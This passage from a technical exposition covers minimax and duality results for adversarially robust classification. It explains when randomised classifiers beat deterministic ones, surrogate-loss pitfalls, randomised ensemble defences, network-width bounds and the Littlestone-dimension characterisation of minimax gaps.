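4. Averaging over the data, the adversarial risk of p equals the average adversarial risk of the classifiers A_t over all thresholds. At least one of them does as well as the average.

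In the example, p is 1/2 outside the interval from −1/2 to 1/2 and 0 inside it. For t below 1/2, the classifier predicts 1 whenever x is outside the interval, and its adversarial risk is 1. For larger t, it always predicts −1, and its risk is 1/2. The average risk over t is 3/4, as expected.

The property behind this is submodularity. Write R_ε(A) for the adversarial risk of guessing 1 exactly on the set A. For any two sets A and B,

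R_ε(A ∪ B) + R_ε(A ∩ B) ≤ R_ε(A) + R_ε(B)

To see why, consider the inputs with label −1. An input within ε of A ∪ B is within ε of A or B, and an input within ε of A ∩ B is within ε of both, so no input counts more often on the left-hand side than on the right-hand side. The same argument works for label 1, using the complements of the sets. If the learner picks A or B with equal probability, the classifiers A_t are A ∪ B and A ∩ B, so the random classifier's risk is half the left-hand side. This risk can be lower than the average risk of A and B, but at least one of A ∪ B and A ∩ B always has a risk no higher than it.

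In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove that, with two labels, a deterministic classifier can match any random one. They also describe which deterministic classifiers to search for a match when the randomness comes from drawing one of several classifiers or from adding noise to the input or the parameters. With several classifiers, each set A_t corresponds to a weighted vote that predicts 1 if the classifiers predicting 1 have a total weight above t. A learner whose class doesn't contain these votes may still gain from randomising.

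Pydi and Jog's own proof in Euclidean space uses the same inequality, which makes the probability of the enlarged set what they call a 2-alternating capacity. Peter Huber and Volker Strassen used such capacities in 1973 to find robust statistical tests. Fan's theorem does not help here, because the risk of an arbitrary decision region can jump as the distribution changes.

Pydi and Jog also give a formula for the value of the game when two labels are equally likely. The value is (1 − D)/2, where D is the fraction of probability left over after as much as possible of one label's probability is paired with the other's, using only pairs of inputs at most 2ε apart. The attacker moves both inputs in each pair to their midpoint, where no classifier can do better than chance. In the example with normal distributions, D is 0.383, which gives the 30.9% found above. The formula also implies that the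 learner can reach zero adversarial risk only if inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart.

### Why a penalty changes the answer

The threshold argument fails when there is a penalty for each attack. Suppose p is 0 at an input with label −1 and reaches a maximum of 0.5 within ε. With a penalty of 0.3, attacking the random classifier gains the attacker 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Attacking the deterministic classifier A_t always succeeds for thresholds below 0.5, gaining 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and is pointless for higher thresholds. The attacker's average gain over thresholds is 0.35, so the random classifier does better than its thresholded versions do on average, and none of them is guaranteed to match it.

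Pinot and colleagues use this effect to improve on any deterministic classifier h₁. They compute the attacker's best reply to h₁, then the best classifier h₂ against that attack. The learner uses h₁ with a probability α larger than both λ and 1 − λ, and otherwise uses h₂. An attack that fools only h₂ then succeeds with a probability below λ, which is less than the penalty for making it, so adding h₂ creates no new attacks worth making. Attacks on h₁ now succeed only some of the time. When the penalty is on the share of inputs moved, the mixture always has a lower worst-case payoff than h₁ alone.

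The result therefore applies to attackers who stop when an attack isn't worthwhile. Security evaluations usually assume that the attacker is limited only in the size of the change. The learner doesn't have this advantage against such an attacker when there are two labels and every rule is allowed.

### Three classes at the corners of a triangle

The threshold argument also requires that there be only two labels. With three, a randomized classifier gives three probabilities at each input, and a single threshold no longer turns them into a prediction.

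Suppose three equally likely classes, A, B and C, are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side length 2. The midpoint of each side is at distance 1 from the corners at its ends, and the centre is at distance about 1.155 from all three corners. If the attacker can move an input by at most ε = 1.1, it can move the input to the middle of a side but not to the centre.

A deterministic classifier gives a single label to the midpoint between A and B, so it is wrong there for at least one of the two classes. The same is true of the other two midpoints. At most one corner can therefore be safe from attack, so the error is at least 2/3, which a classifier that always guesses A achieves.

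A random classifier can do better. No point is within 1.1 of all three corners, so the learner never has to choose between more than two classes and can toss a fair coin when there are two. Every attack then succeeds at most half the time. The attacker can guarantee an error of at least 1/2 by moving each input to one of its two nearest midpoints at random, because each midpoint then holds two classes in equal numbers. These two strategies therefore form a saddle point with error 1/2.

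The random classifier can be an equal mixture of two rules. One assigns the midpoints AB, BC and CA to A, B and C, and the other assigns them to B, C and A. An attacker who knows which rule is in use can fool it on every input, because each corner has one neighbouring midpoint with the wrong label. But that midpoint differs between the two rules, so an attacker who doesn't know which rule is in use succeeds only half the time.

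The attacker needs to randomise too when it moves first. If it must send all the inputs of a class to the same place, it can bring at most two classes together, and a learner who knows the attack errs only 1/3 of the time.

| ε | Best deterministic error | Best random error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From 1 to just below 1.155 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1.155 or more | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The gap can be larger with more classes. In nine or more dimensions, ten equally likely classes can each sit at a single point, with every two points at distance 2. With ε = 1.1, the best deterministic predictor has error 0.9, and the best randomised one still has error 0.5. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025) also finds cases in which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable adversarial risk.

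For a finite data set, the learner can find the best random classifier by linear programming. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) assigns each example a probability of being classified correctly under attack. Whenever the attacker can move a set of examples with different labels to a common point, their probabilities sum to at most 1. In the triangle, these constraints are q_A + q_B ≤ 1, q_B + q_C ≤ 1 and q_C + q_A ≤ 1. Adding them shows that the average probability is at most 1/2. If the attacker can move all three examples to the centre, the three probabilities sum to at most 1, so the average is at most 1/3. A deterministic classifier must satisfy the same constraints with every probability equal to 0 or 1.

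The dual of this linear programme gives the attacker's random moves. Large data sets have too many overlapping groups of examples to list, but leaving out the larger groups still gives a lower bound on the error.

A learner who predicts label probabilities under a convex loss such as cross-entropy doesn't need to randomise. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) breaks such problems into a small game at each perturbed input, where the learner picks the label probabilities and the opponent picks weights on the labels. Both players choose from compact convex sets, so Fan's theorem applies to each game.

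### What the least favourable attack shows about the best classifier

In practice people train with a surrogate loss, a decreasing function φ of the margin that is easier to minimise than 0–1 loss. Frank and Niles-Weed assume only that φ is non-negative, non-increasing and lower semicontinuous, and that it tends to zero for large margins, so φ need not be convex. The data may have any distribution in Euclidean space, and the learner may use any measurable score, including one that takes infinite values.

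Their proof first enlarges the problem to make it convex, so that a standard duality theorem applies. They treat the losses for the two labels at each input as two separate functions, and require only that no weighted average of the two is smaller than a single score could achieve. They then show that a single score reaches the same value as the larger problem.

They also prove that the two conditions for a saddle point can be checked one input at a time, so at each input f* is the best score for the label probabilities after the attack. In the example with normal distributions, the log-odds of label 1 are 2x before the least favourable attack and x after it. The robust score is therefore x for logistic loss and x/2 for the exponential loss e^(−m), where m is the margin. Both scores increase with x, so the same attack is worst for both. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that, in general, a single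 attack is least favourable for all these losses.

A least favourable attack is optimal against every robust classifier, which may explain transfer attacks, where inputs altered to fool one network also fool others. Pinot and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that an attack designed to work on all classifiers is never optimal against any one of them, but their model penalises the attacker. The explanation strictly covers only classifiers that minimise the adversarial risk, and ordinary networks may be far from doing so. Frank and Niles-Weed also left open how to compute a least favourable attack.

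With the normal distributions and ε = 0.5, the least favourable distribution has only one Bayes classifier up to sets of probability zero, the sign of x, so this is the only robust classifier. If ε is more than 1, the attacker can make the two distributions identical, and the learner can do no better than always guess the same label. Either label works equally well, so there is more than one robust classifier.

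This matters for training, because a convex surrogate loss can then approach its minimum while the adversarial risk stays far above its own. Suppose both labels are equally likely and X has the same uniform distribution for each, on an interval shorter than ε. Always guessing 1 has an adversarial risk of 1/2, which is the lowest possible. Now consider a score of 1/n on the left half of the interval and −1/n on the right half. The attacker can move any input to the half where it is misclassified, so the classifier is wrong on every attacked input and its adversarial risk is 1. But its adversarial logistic loss is log(1 + e^(1/n)), which approaches the smallest possible value, log 2, as n grows.

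A loss that isn't convex can avoid this problem. Let φ be 1 for negative margins and fall linearly to 0 at a margin of 1. The scores above then have a surrogate risk of 1, while a constant score of 1 has a surrogate risk of 1/2. Meunier and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no convex loss is a reliable substitute for 0–1 loss under attack. This makes another of their results less useful, that deterministic classifiers have no duality gap if the loss and the set of parameters are convex.

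*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) connects the success of surrogate losses to whether the best classifier is unique. It defines two optimal decision regions as equivalent up to degeneracy if every set that contains their intersection and lies within their union is also optimal. In the example just given, the empty region and the whole interval are both optimal, but half the interval is not, so the best classifier isn't unique in this sense. The paper also bounds a classifier's excess adversarial risk (the amount above the minimum) in terms of its excess surrogate risk. Earlier consistency results showed only whether the first goes to zero with the second, not how fast.

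*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (November 2026) describes good classifiers without solving the game. It compares a classifier's adversarial risk with the smallest error possible without an attacker. The difference is at most the sum of the classifier's ordinary excess error and the probability that an input lies close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to change its label, and at least half that sum. For the sign of x in the normal example, the ordinary excess error is 0 and the probability of being within 0.5 of the boundary is 0.242, so the difference must be between 0.121 and 0.242. The actual difference is 0.150. A learner therefore needs a boundary that is close to the ordinary best one and has few inputs near it.

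### Random classifiers in experiments

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a defence called Boosted Adversarial Training. They train one network on inputs that an attack has altered to fool it (adversarial training), then train a second network normally on inputs altered to fool the first. For each prediction, the defence uses the second network with probability 0.2 and the first otherwise.

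On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the reported accuracy under attack was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 40% and 26%. Accuracy without an attack fell from 83% to 80% on CIFAR-10.

Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks, adjusting each network's probability in the mixture during training. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 by more than 1%. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four, and they warned that the experiments required too much computation for them to draw precise conclusions.

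The larger gains did not hold up under a stronger attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) re-evaluated the defence of Pinot and colleagues with an attack designed for random mixtures and concluded that the reported improvement had given a false sense of security. The original evaluation had also adapted its attack to the mixture, but that attack was too weak to find the worst inputs. A weak attack gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk, so a defence can look better simply because it makes the worst inputs harder to find.

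Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, asked when random mixtures help. They prove that a mixture's adversarial risk is never higher than that of its worst member. They also construct a case where averaging the members' scores into one deterministic classifier gives a higher adversarial risk than any member has. The guarantee for mixtures is still weak, because a learner could use the best member instead.

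In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) update the networks, the probabilities of using them and a randomised attack together. They prove that an idealised, continuous-time version of this method converges to the equilibrium at a rate of 1/T after time T, and they report good results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The proof does not cover training a handful of real networks, whose robustness still has to be measured with the strongest attacks available.

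## What if the predictors are a neural network or an infinite list of rules?

A neural network alternates weighted sums with simple non-linear functions, and training adjusts the weights. The loss may be convex in the network's prediction, but it is rarely convex in the weights. For example, a network that multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b, computes the function abx. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the function x, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives the function 0. If the label equals the input, the loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but positive at (0, 0), so it is not convex in the weights.

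The upper and lower values depend on which functions the learner can choose, not on how the weights encode them. Here the functions are the multiples of x, which form a convex set, so Fan's theorem applies just as it does to linear regression. If the loss is convex in the prediction and nature's side meets the conditions of Fan's theorem, the two values can differ only when the set of functions isn't convex.

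### A network that is too narrow

The functions that a network of fixed size can compute usually don't form a convex set. For example, consider a network with one hidden unit that computes v·max(0, wx), where v and w lie between −1 and 1 and the function max(0, ·) is called a ReLU. If x can only be 1 or −1, this network can give a non-zero prediction for at most one of the two inputs. Suppose the label is always 1, the loss is squared error, and nature chooses how often x is −1.

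If the learner commits first, nature always shows the input where the learner predicts 0, for a loss of 1, but if nature commits first, the learner predicts 1 for the more common input and is wrong at most half the time.

| What the learner may choose | Upper value | Lower value |
|---|---|---|
| One network with one unit | 1 | 1/2 |
| A random draw between such networks | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The average prediction of such networks | 1/4 | 1/4 |
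| One network with two units | 0 | 0 |

Randomising closes the gap whatever the shape of the loss, provided the weights have a closed, bounded range and the loss is bounded and continuous. If the loss is convex, averaging also closes the gap and does at least as well as randomising. The network with two units can add the two functions in full, so it predicts 1 for both inputs.

### Wide networks contain averages of narrow ones

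N networks run side by side, with their outputs averaged, form a single network N times as wide. This leads to a bound on the gap for a finite list of K groups when the loss is convex in the prediction and lies between 0 and 1.

1. Let L be the lower value for networks of some width. Randomising doesn't change the lower value but makes the upper value equal to it, so some random draw of networks has a risk of about L or less in every group.
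2. Draw N networks independently in this way. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that their average risk in a given group is more than ε too high is at most e^(−2Nε²).
3. If N is larger than ln K/(2ε²), the chances for all K groups add up to less than 1. So some set of N networks has an average risk of about L + ε or less in every group.
4. The network that averages their predictions does at least as well in every group.

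A wide network that moves first is therefore at most ε worse than a narrow network that moves second. With ten groups and ε = 0.05, the wide network must be 461 times as wide as the narrow one. Repeated play required the same number of rounds earlier. Averaging the networks from those rounds is one way to build the wide network, if the learner can train each of them to its best possible fit.

The lower value can't rise as networks get wider, and it can't fall below 0, so it must level off. After that, making the network 461 times wider hardly changes the lower value, and the duality gap for the wider network is at most slightly more than ε. The gap therefore shrinks to zero as width grows. We can't tell from this argument how wide a network must be in practice, or whether gradient training will find the right weights.

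### When nature is also a network

*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which both players train a network. In a generative adversarial network, for example, a generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The payoff isn't convex or concave in either player's weights, but it is concave in the discriminator's function and linear in the distribution of the generator's images.

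The discriminator player can combine two networks by averaging their outputs, and the generator player can combine two by flipping a coin to decide which one produces each image. If both players may use all such combinations, and the sets of functions and distributions are compact, the two values are equal by Sion's theorem.

A single larger network can also approximate a mixture of generators. Suppose each generator turns a random number between 0 and 1 into an image. The larger network runs the first generator when the number falls in the first part of the interval, the second when it falls in the next part, and so on. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't switch instantly between generators, but the error is at most 1/R if the weights can be as large as about R.

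Gidel and colleagues combine these facts to prove that, when payoffs are linear in both players' functions or distributions, two networks with p weights each can come close to an equilibrium in which neither loses more than a small amount to any opponent of limited size. The opponent's size is limited because guarding against every opponent with q weights, to within ε, requires averaging about q/ε² networks. If each of these also has q weights, the total is q²/ε². So p weights protect against opponents with about ε√p weights, ignoring constants and logarithms.

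This guarantee is weak for networks of practical size. With 100 million weights and ε = 0.1, it covers only opponents with about 1,000 weights. Gidel and colleagues argue that far smaller combinations often suffice, and that an opponent of limited capacity is a more realistic standard than an unlimited one. A generator that must fool every possible discriminator has to reproduce the exact distribution of real images, which is much harder than producing images that look real to people.

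They also trained a single pair of networks to play a version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide equal armies among several battlefields and try to outnumber each other on as many as possible. A fixed division is easy to beat, so a good player must randomise. With three battlefields, the networks learned to avoid both dividing troops evenly and sending them all to one place, and over 40 training runs their average loss to a best reply fell. The networks used 16 random inputs, while the theorem allows only one, so the experiment suggests that the conclusion holds beyond the case the theorem covers.

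Ordinary robust learning doesn't fit this theorem exactly, because squared error and logarithmic loss aren't linear in the prediction. The averaging argument for groups covers those losses, but it is limited to mixtures of a finite list of distributions.

### Committing first without a saddle point

A learner who can't get a saddle point can still look for the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk. Game theorists call this predictor, together with nature's best reply to it, a Stackelberg or leader–follower equilibrium, because the learner moves first and nature responds after seeing the predictor. Unlike a saddle point, this equilibrium doesn't require the predictor to be a best reply to nature's distribution.

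*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions for both. In its game, nature moves the training data within a Wasserstein ball to get a distribution D, then picks any P with KL(D, P) ≤ γ. The arguments are in the opposite order from the KL balls described earlier, so P may include data that D doesn't. With γ = 0.1, nature can put up to 9.5% of the probability anywhere. The set of all such P is still convex, and it is weakly compact because the data are bounded.

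A leader–follower equilibrium exists if the parameters form a compact set and the loss is non-negative, lower semicontinuous in the parameters, upper semicontinuous in the data, and limited in its growth. The growth limit holds automatically here if the loss is bounded. The set of distributions nature can choose from is compact, so every predictor has a worst distribution. The worst-case risk is a supremum of lower semicontinuous functions, so it is also lower semicontinuous and has a minimum on the compact parameter set. The proof doesn't use convexity, so the result covers neural networks with bounded weights.

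Liu and colleagues prove that the two orders give equal values without requiring a compact parameter set. They do require the set to be convex and the loss to be convex in the parameters, which rules out most neural networks. Their proof uses Sion's theorem and shows that nature's optimum exists. They also write the learner's side as a minimum, but their conditions don't guarantee that one exists. For example, the loss e^(−θ), with θ any real number, satisfies all the conditions but has no minimum. Guaranteeing a saddle point requires a further condition, such as a compact parameter set.

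When there is only a leader–follower equilibrium, training by alternating best replies can cycle, as the network with one unit shows. Suppose the network predicts 1 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1. Nature's best reply is to make every input −1. The learner's best reply to that is the mirror-image network, which predicts 0 for x = 1 and 1 for x = −1. Nature then makes every input 1, the learner returns to the first network, and the worst-case risk stays at 1.

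Finding the hardest distribution first doesn't help either. That distribution gives each input probability 1/2, and both networks are optimal against it with a risk of 1/2, but each has a worst-case risk of 1. The learner also can't confirm that a network is robust by comparing its worst-case risk with the smallest risk under some mixture, because the difference is always at least 1/2. Worst-case risk doesn't distinguish useful networks from useless ones here, since a network that always predicts 0 also has a worst-case risk of 1.

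The guarantee still holds, since it depends only on the upper value. Gidel and colleagues point out that a leader–follower equilibrium is the natural goal when an attacker chooses its attack after seeing the classifier. Adversarial training follows this order by searching for new worst inputs before each update of the weights. But in poker, players commit without seeing each other's strategies, so a saddle point describes the game better. Gidel and colleagues add that when both players train by small steps of similar size, neither can find a best reply at every step, so training needs a pair of networks where it can settle.

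Liu and colleagues were mainly concerned with robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls on new data as training continues. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 given ordinary adversarial training peaked at 52.9% accuracy under attack and ended at 45.2%. Their method reduced the decline but didn't raise the peak, reaching 52.0% and ending at 48.6%. Its accuracy without an attack was 83.3%, compared with 84.8% for ordinary adversarial training. The experiment doesn't test either equilibrium theorem. The network's loss isn't convex in its weights, and even if a best set of weights exists, training may not find it.

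### The larger-number game

Even when the learner can randomise, there can be a gap if the list of predictors is infinite. In the earlier game, the learner and nature each name a positive integer, and the larger one wins. If the learner wins ties, its losses are as follows, with the pattern continuing forever.

| Learner's number | Nature names 1 | Nature names 2 | Nature names 3 | Nature names 4 |
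|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the learner names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, halving each time. Nature can name 11 and win with probability 1023/1024. Against any other distribution, nature can also win with probability as close to 1 as it likes, because the probability of the learner naming a number above n shrinks to zero as n grows. The upper value is therefore 1 and the lower value 0, the widest gap possible when every loss is 0 or 1.

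Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, proved that this triangular pattern is the only obstacle in games where the losses are all 0 or 1. If there is a limit to the size of the triangles in the table of losses, the upper and lower values are equal when both players may randomise. A triangle may use any selection of rows and columns, in any order. The theorem needs no topological assumptions, and both players' lists may be infinite.

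They also show that when a game's table has finite VC dimension, the two values are equal in the game and in each of its subgames if and only if the table contains no infinite triangle. (In a subgame, each player may use only some of the original choices.) Holzman removed the restriction on the VC dimension, so the two values are equal in a 0–1 game and in each of its subgames exactly when none of these games is the larger-number game.

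The theorem needs a condition on subgames because a game can contain the larger-number game and still have equal values. For example, if nature may also name infinity, which beats every integer, nature always wins and both values are 1.

Holzman also gives conditions that are easier to check. For example, the values are equal if every row of the table of losses contains only finitely many 1s, or if no column contains more than some fixed number of them. So they are equal in a game where the learner and nature each name a positive integer and the learner loses only if the two match. For any N, the learner can draw from 1 to N with equal probability and lose at most 1/N of the time, so both values are 0. But no robust predictor exists, because every distribution gives some number a positive probability, and nature can name that number.

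### Why the triangle is the only obstacle

In their proof, Hanneke and colleagues start from a game with a gap, meaning that its lower value α is less than its upper value β, and find the larger-number game inside it.

1. Build a sequence of stages. At each stage, the learner picks a random strategy with a risk of at most α against everything nature has used so far. Nature then picks one that gives a risk of at least β to every predictor the learner has used so far. Both strategies exist by von Neumann's theorem, because a game against a finite list is in effect finite.
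2. Because the VC dimension is finite, each player can replace its strategy with an equal-weight draw from m choices, where m is the same at every stage. This costs at most (β − α)/3.
3. For any two stages, write down two m × m tables of losses. In one, the learner's choices come from the earlier stage and nature's from the later, so the average loss is at least (α + 2β)/3. In the other, the learner's choices come from the later stage, so the average loss is at most (2α + β)/3.
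4. There are only finitely many pairs of such tables. By a theorem of Frank Ramsey, infinitely many of the stages can be chosen so that any two of them give the same pair.
5. The two tables have different averages, so at some position the loss is 1 when nature's stage is later and 0 when the learner's stage is later. Keep only the choices at this position, taking the learner's from every other stage and nature's from the stages between.

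Whichever player's choice comes from the later stage now wins, which is the larger-number game.

Holzman avoids the VC dimension by treating each predictor as the infinite sequence of its losses, each 0 or 1, against nature's choices. The set of all such sequences is compact, so adding the missing limits to the learner's list makes the two values equal. The learner doesn't need these limits if the game doesn't contain the larger-number game, because a random draw from the original predictors can then do almost as well as any limit against every choice nature has.

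### Which classes of classifiers qualify

In the learning version of the game, the learner picks a classifier from a class and nature picks a labelled example from a set. The loss is 1 if the classifier gets the label wrong. Nature may randomise, so Γ contains every distribution supported on countably many examples.

Hanneke and colleagues show that the values are equal if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. Suppose we ask for the label of one input, choose the next input according to the answer, and continue for n questions. The Littlestone dimension is the largest n for which we can plan the questions so that every possible sequence of answers matches some classifier in the class. It is also the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner can be forced to make when examples arrive one at a time and some classifier in the class is always right. Saharon Shelah proved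 that a class with a finite Littlestone dimension can contain triangles only up to some fixed size.

Two simple classes show the difference:

- **Single points.** Each classifier labels one integer 1 and all others 0. The Littlestone dimension is 1.
- **Thresholds.** Each classifier has an integer t and labels x as 1 if x ≥ t. The Littlestone dimension is infinite, because among 2ⁿ thresholds each question can rule out half, which allows n questions for any n.

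Suppose the learner's class is the single points and nature uses only examples with label 0. The ideal classifier would label everything 0, but it isn't in the class. The learner can approximate it by drawing one of N classifiers at random, and will be wrong on any example at most 1/N of the time.

Now suppose nature uses only examples with label 1 against the thresholds, and x may be any integer, positive or negative. A classifier is wrong when t > x, so each player wants to name the smaller number. Whatever distribution the learner chooses for t, nature can pick an x below almost all of it, so the upper value is 1. If nature commits first, the learner can put t below almost all of nature's distribution, so the lower value is 0. Again the class lacks the ideal classifier, which always predicts 1, but no mixture of thresholds can approximate it on every x at once. Adding it to the class closes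 the gap.

The VC dimension is not enough to detect the problem, since it is 1 for thresholds, which are easy to learn from random samples. A learner can do well with thresholds if it knows that the data come from one fixed distribution, but not if it has to guard against all distributions.

For any class with finite Littlestone dimension and any set of examples, the minimax theorem also implies that either classifiers can be drawn at random from the class so that the chance of error on each example is at most ε, or there is a short list of examples on which every classifier in the class is wrong more than a fraction ε/2 of the time. The length of the list depends on ε and the VC dimension, not on the number of examples. Hanneke and colleagues use this to build a learner that predicts by majority vote among a limited number of classifiers from the class and makes at most a constant times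 as many mistakes as the best possible learner. Earlier work had used a minimax theorem to show that good randomised learners exist, but that argument needed compactness and didn't construct them.

These results concern losses of 0 or 1, so they don't directly cover games where nature chooses among groups or distributions in a ball, because the risks there can fall between 0 and 1. Holzman reports that Steve Hanneke has extended the theorem to all bounded payoffs. In that version, the forbidden pattern is a triangle in which every entry on one side of the diagonal exceeds every entry on the other by at least some fixed amount. The earlier example with a total variation ball contains such a triangle. If nature moves probability 0.1 from 0 to n, the learner who named a has a risk of 0.1 when n ≥ a and 0 otherwise.

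A network that takes a real number as input can compute any threshold, so its Littlestone dimension is infinite. On a computer the weights have only finitely many possible settings, so the class is finite and the minimax and maximin values are equal if the learner can randomise. But this can hide the fact that the ideal predictor is missing from the class. For example, if t and x must both lie between −1,000 and 1,000, the learner always chooses t = −1,000 and is never wrong, but only because nature can't choose a lower x. The learner should suspect this problem when the best strategy sits at the edge of the allowed range and moves whenever the range grows.
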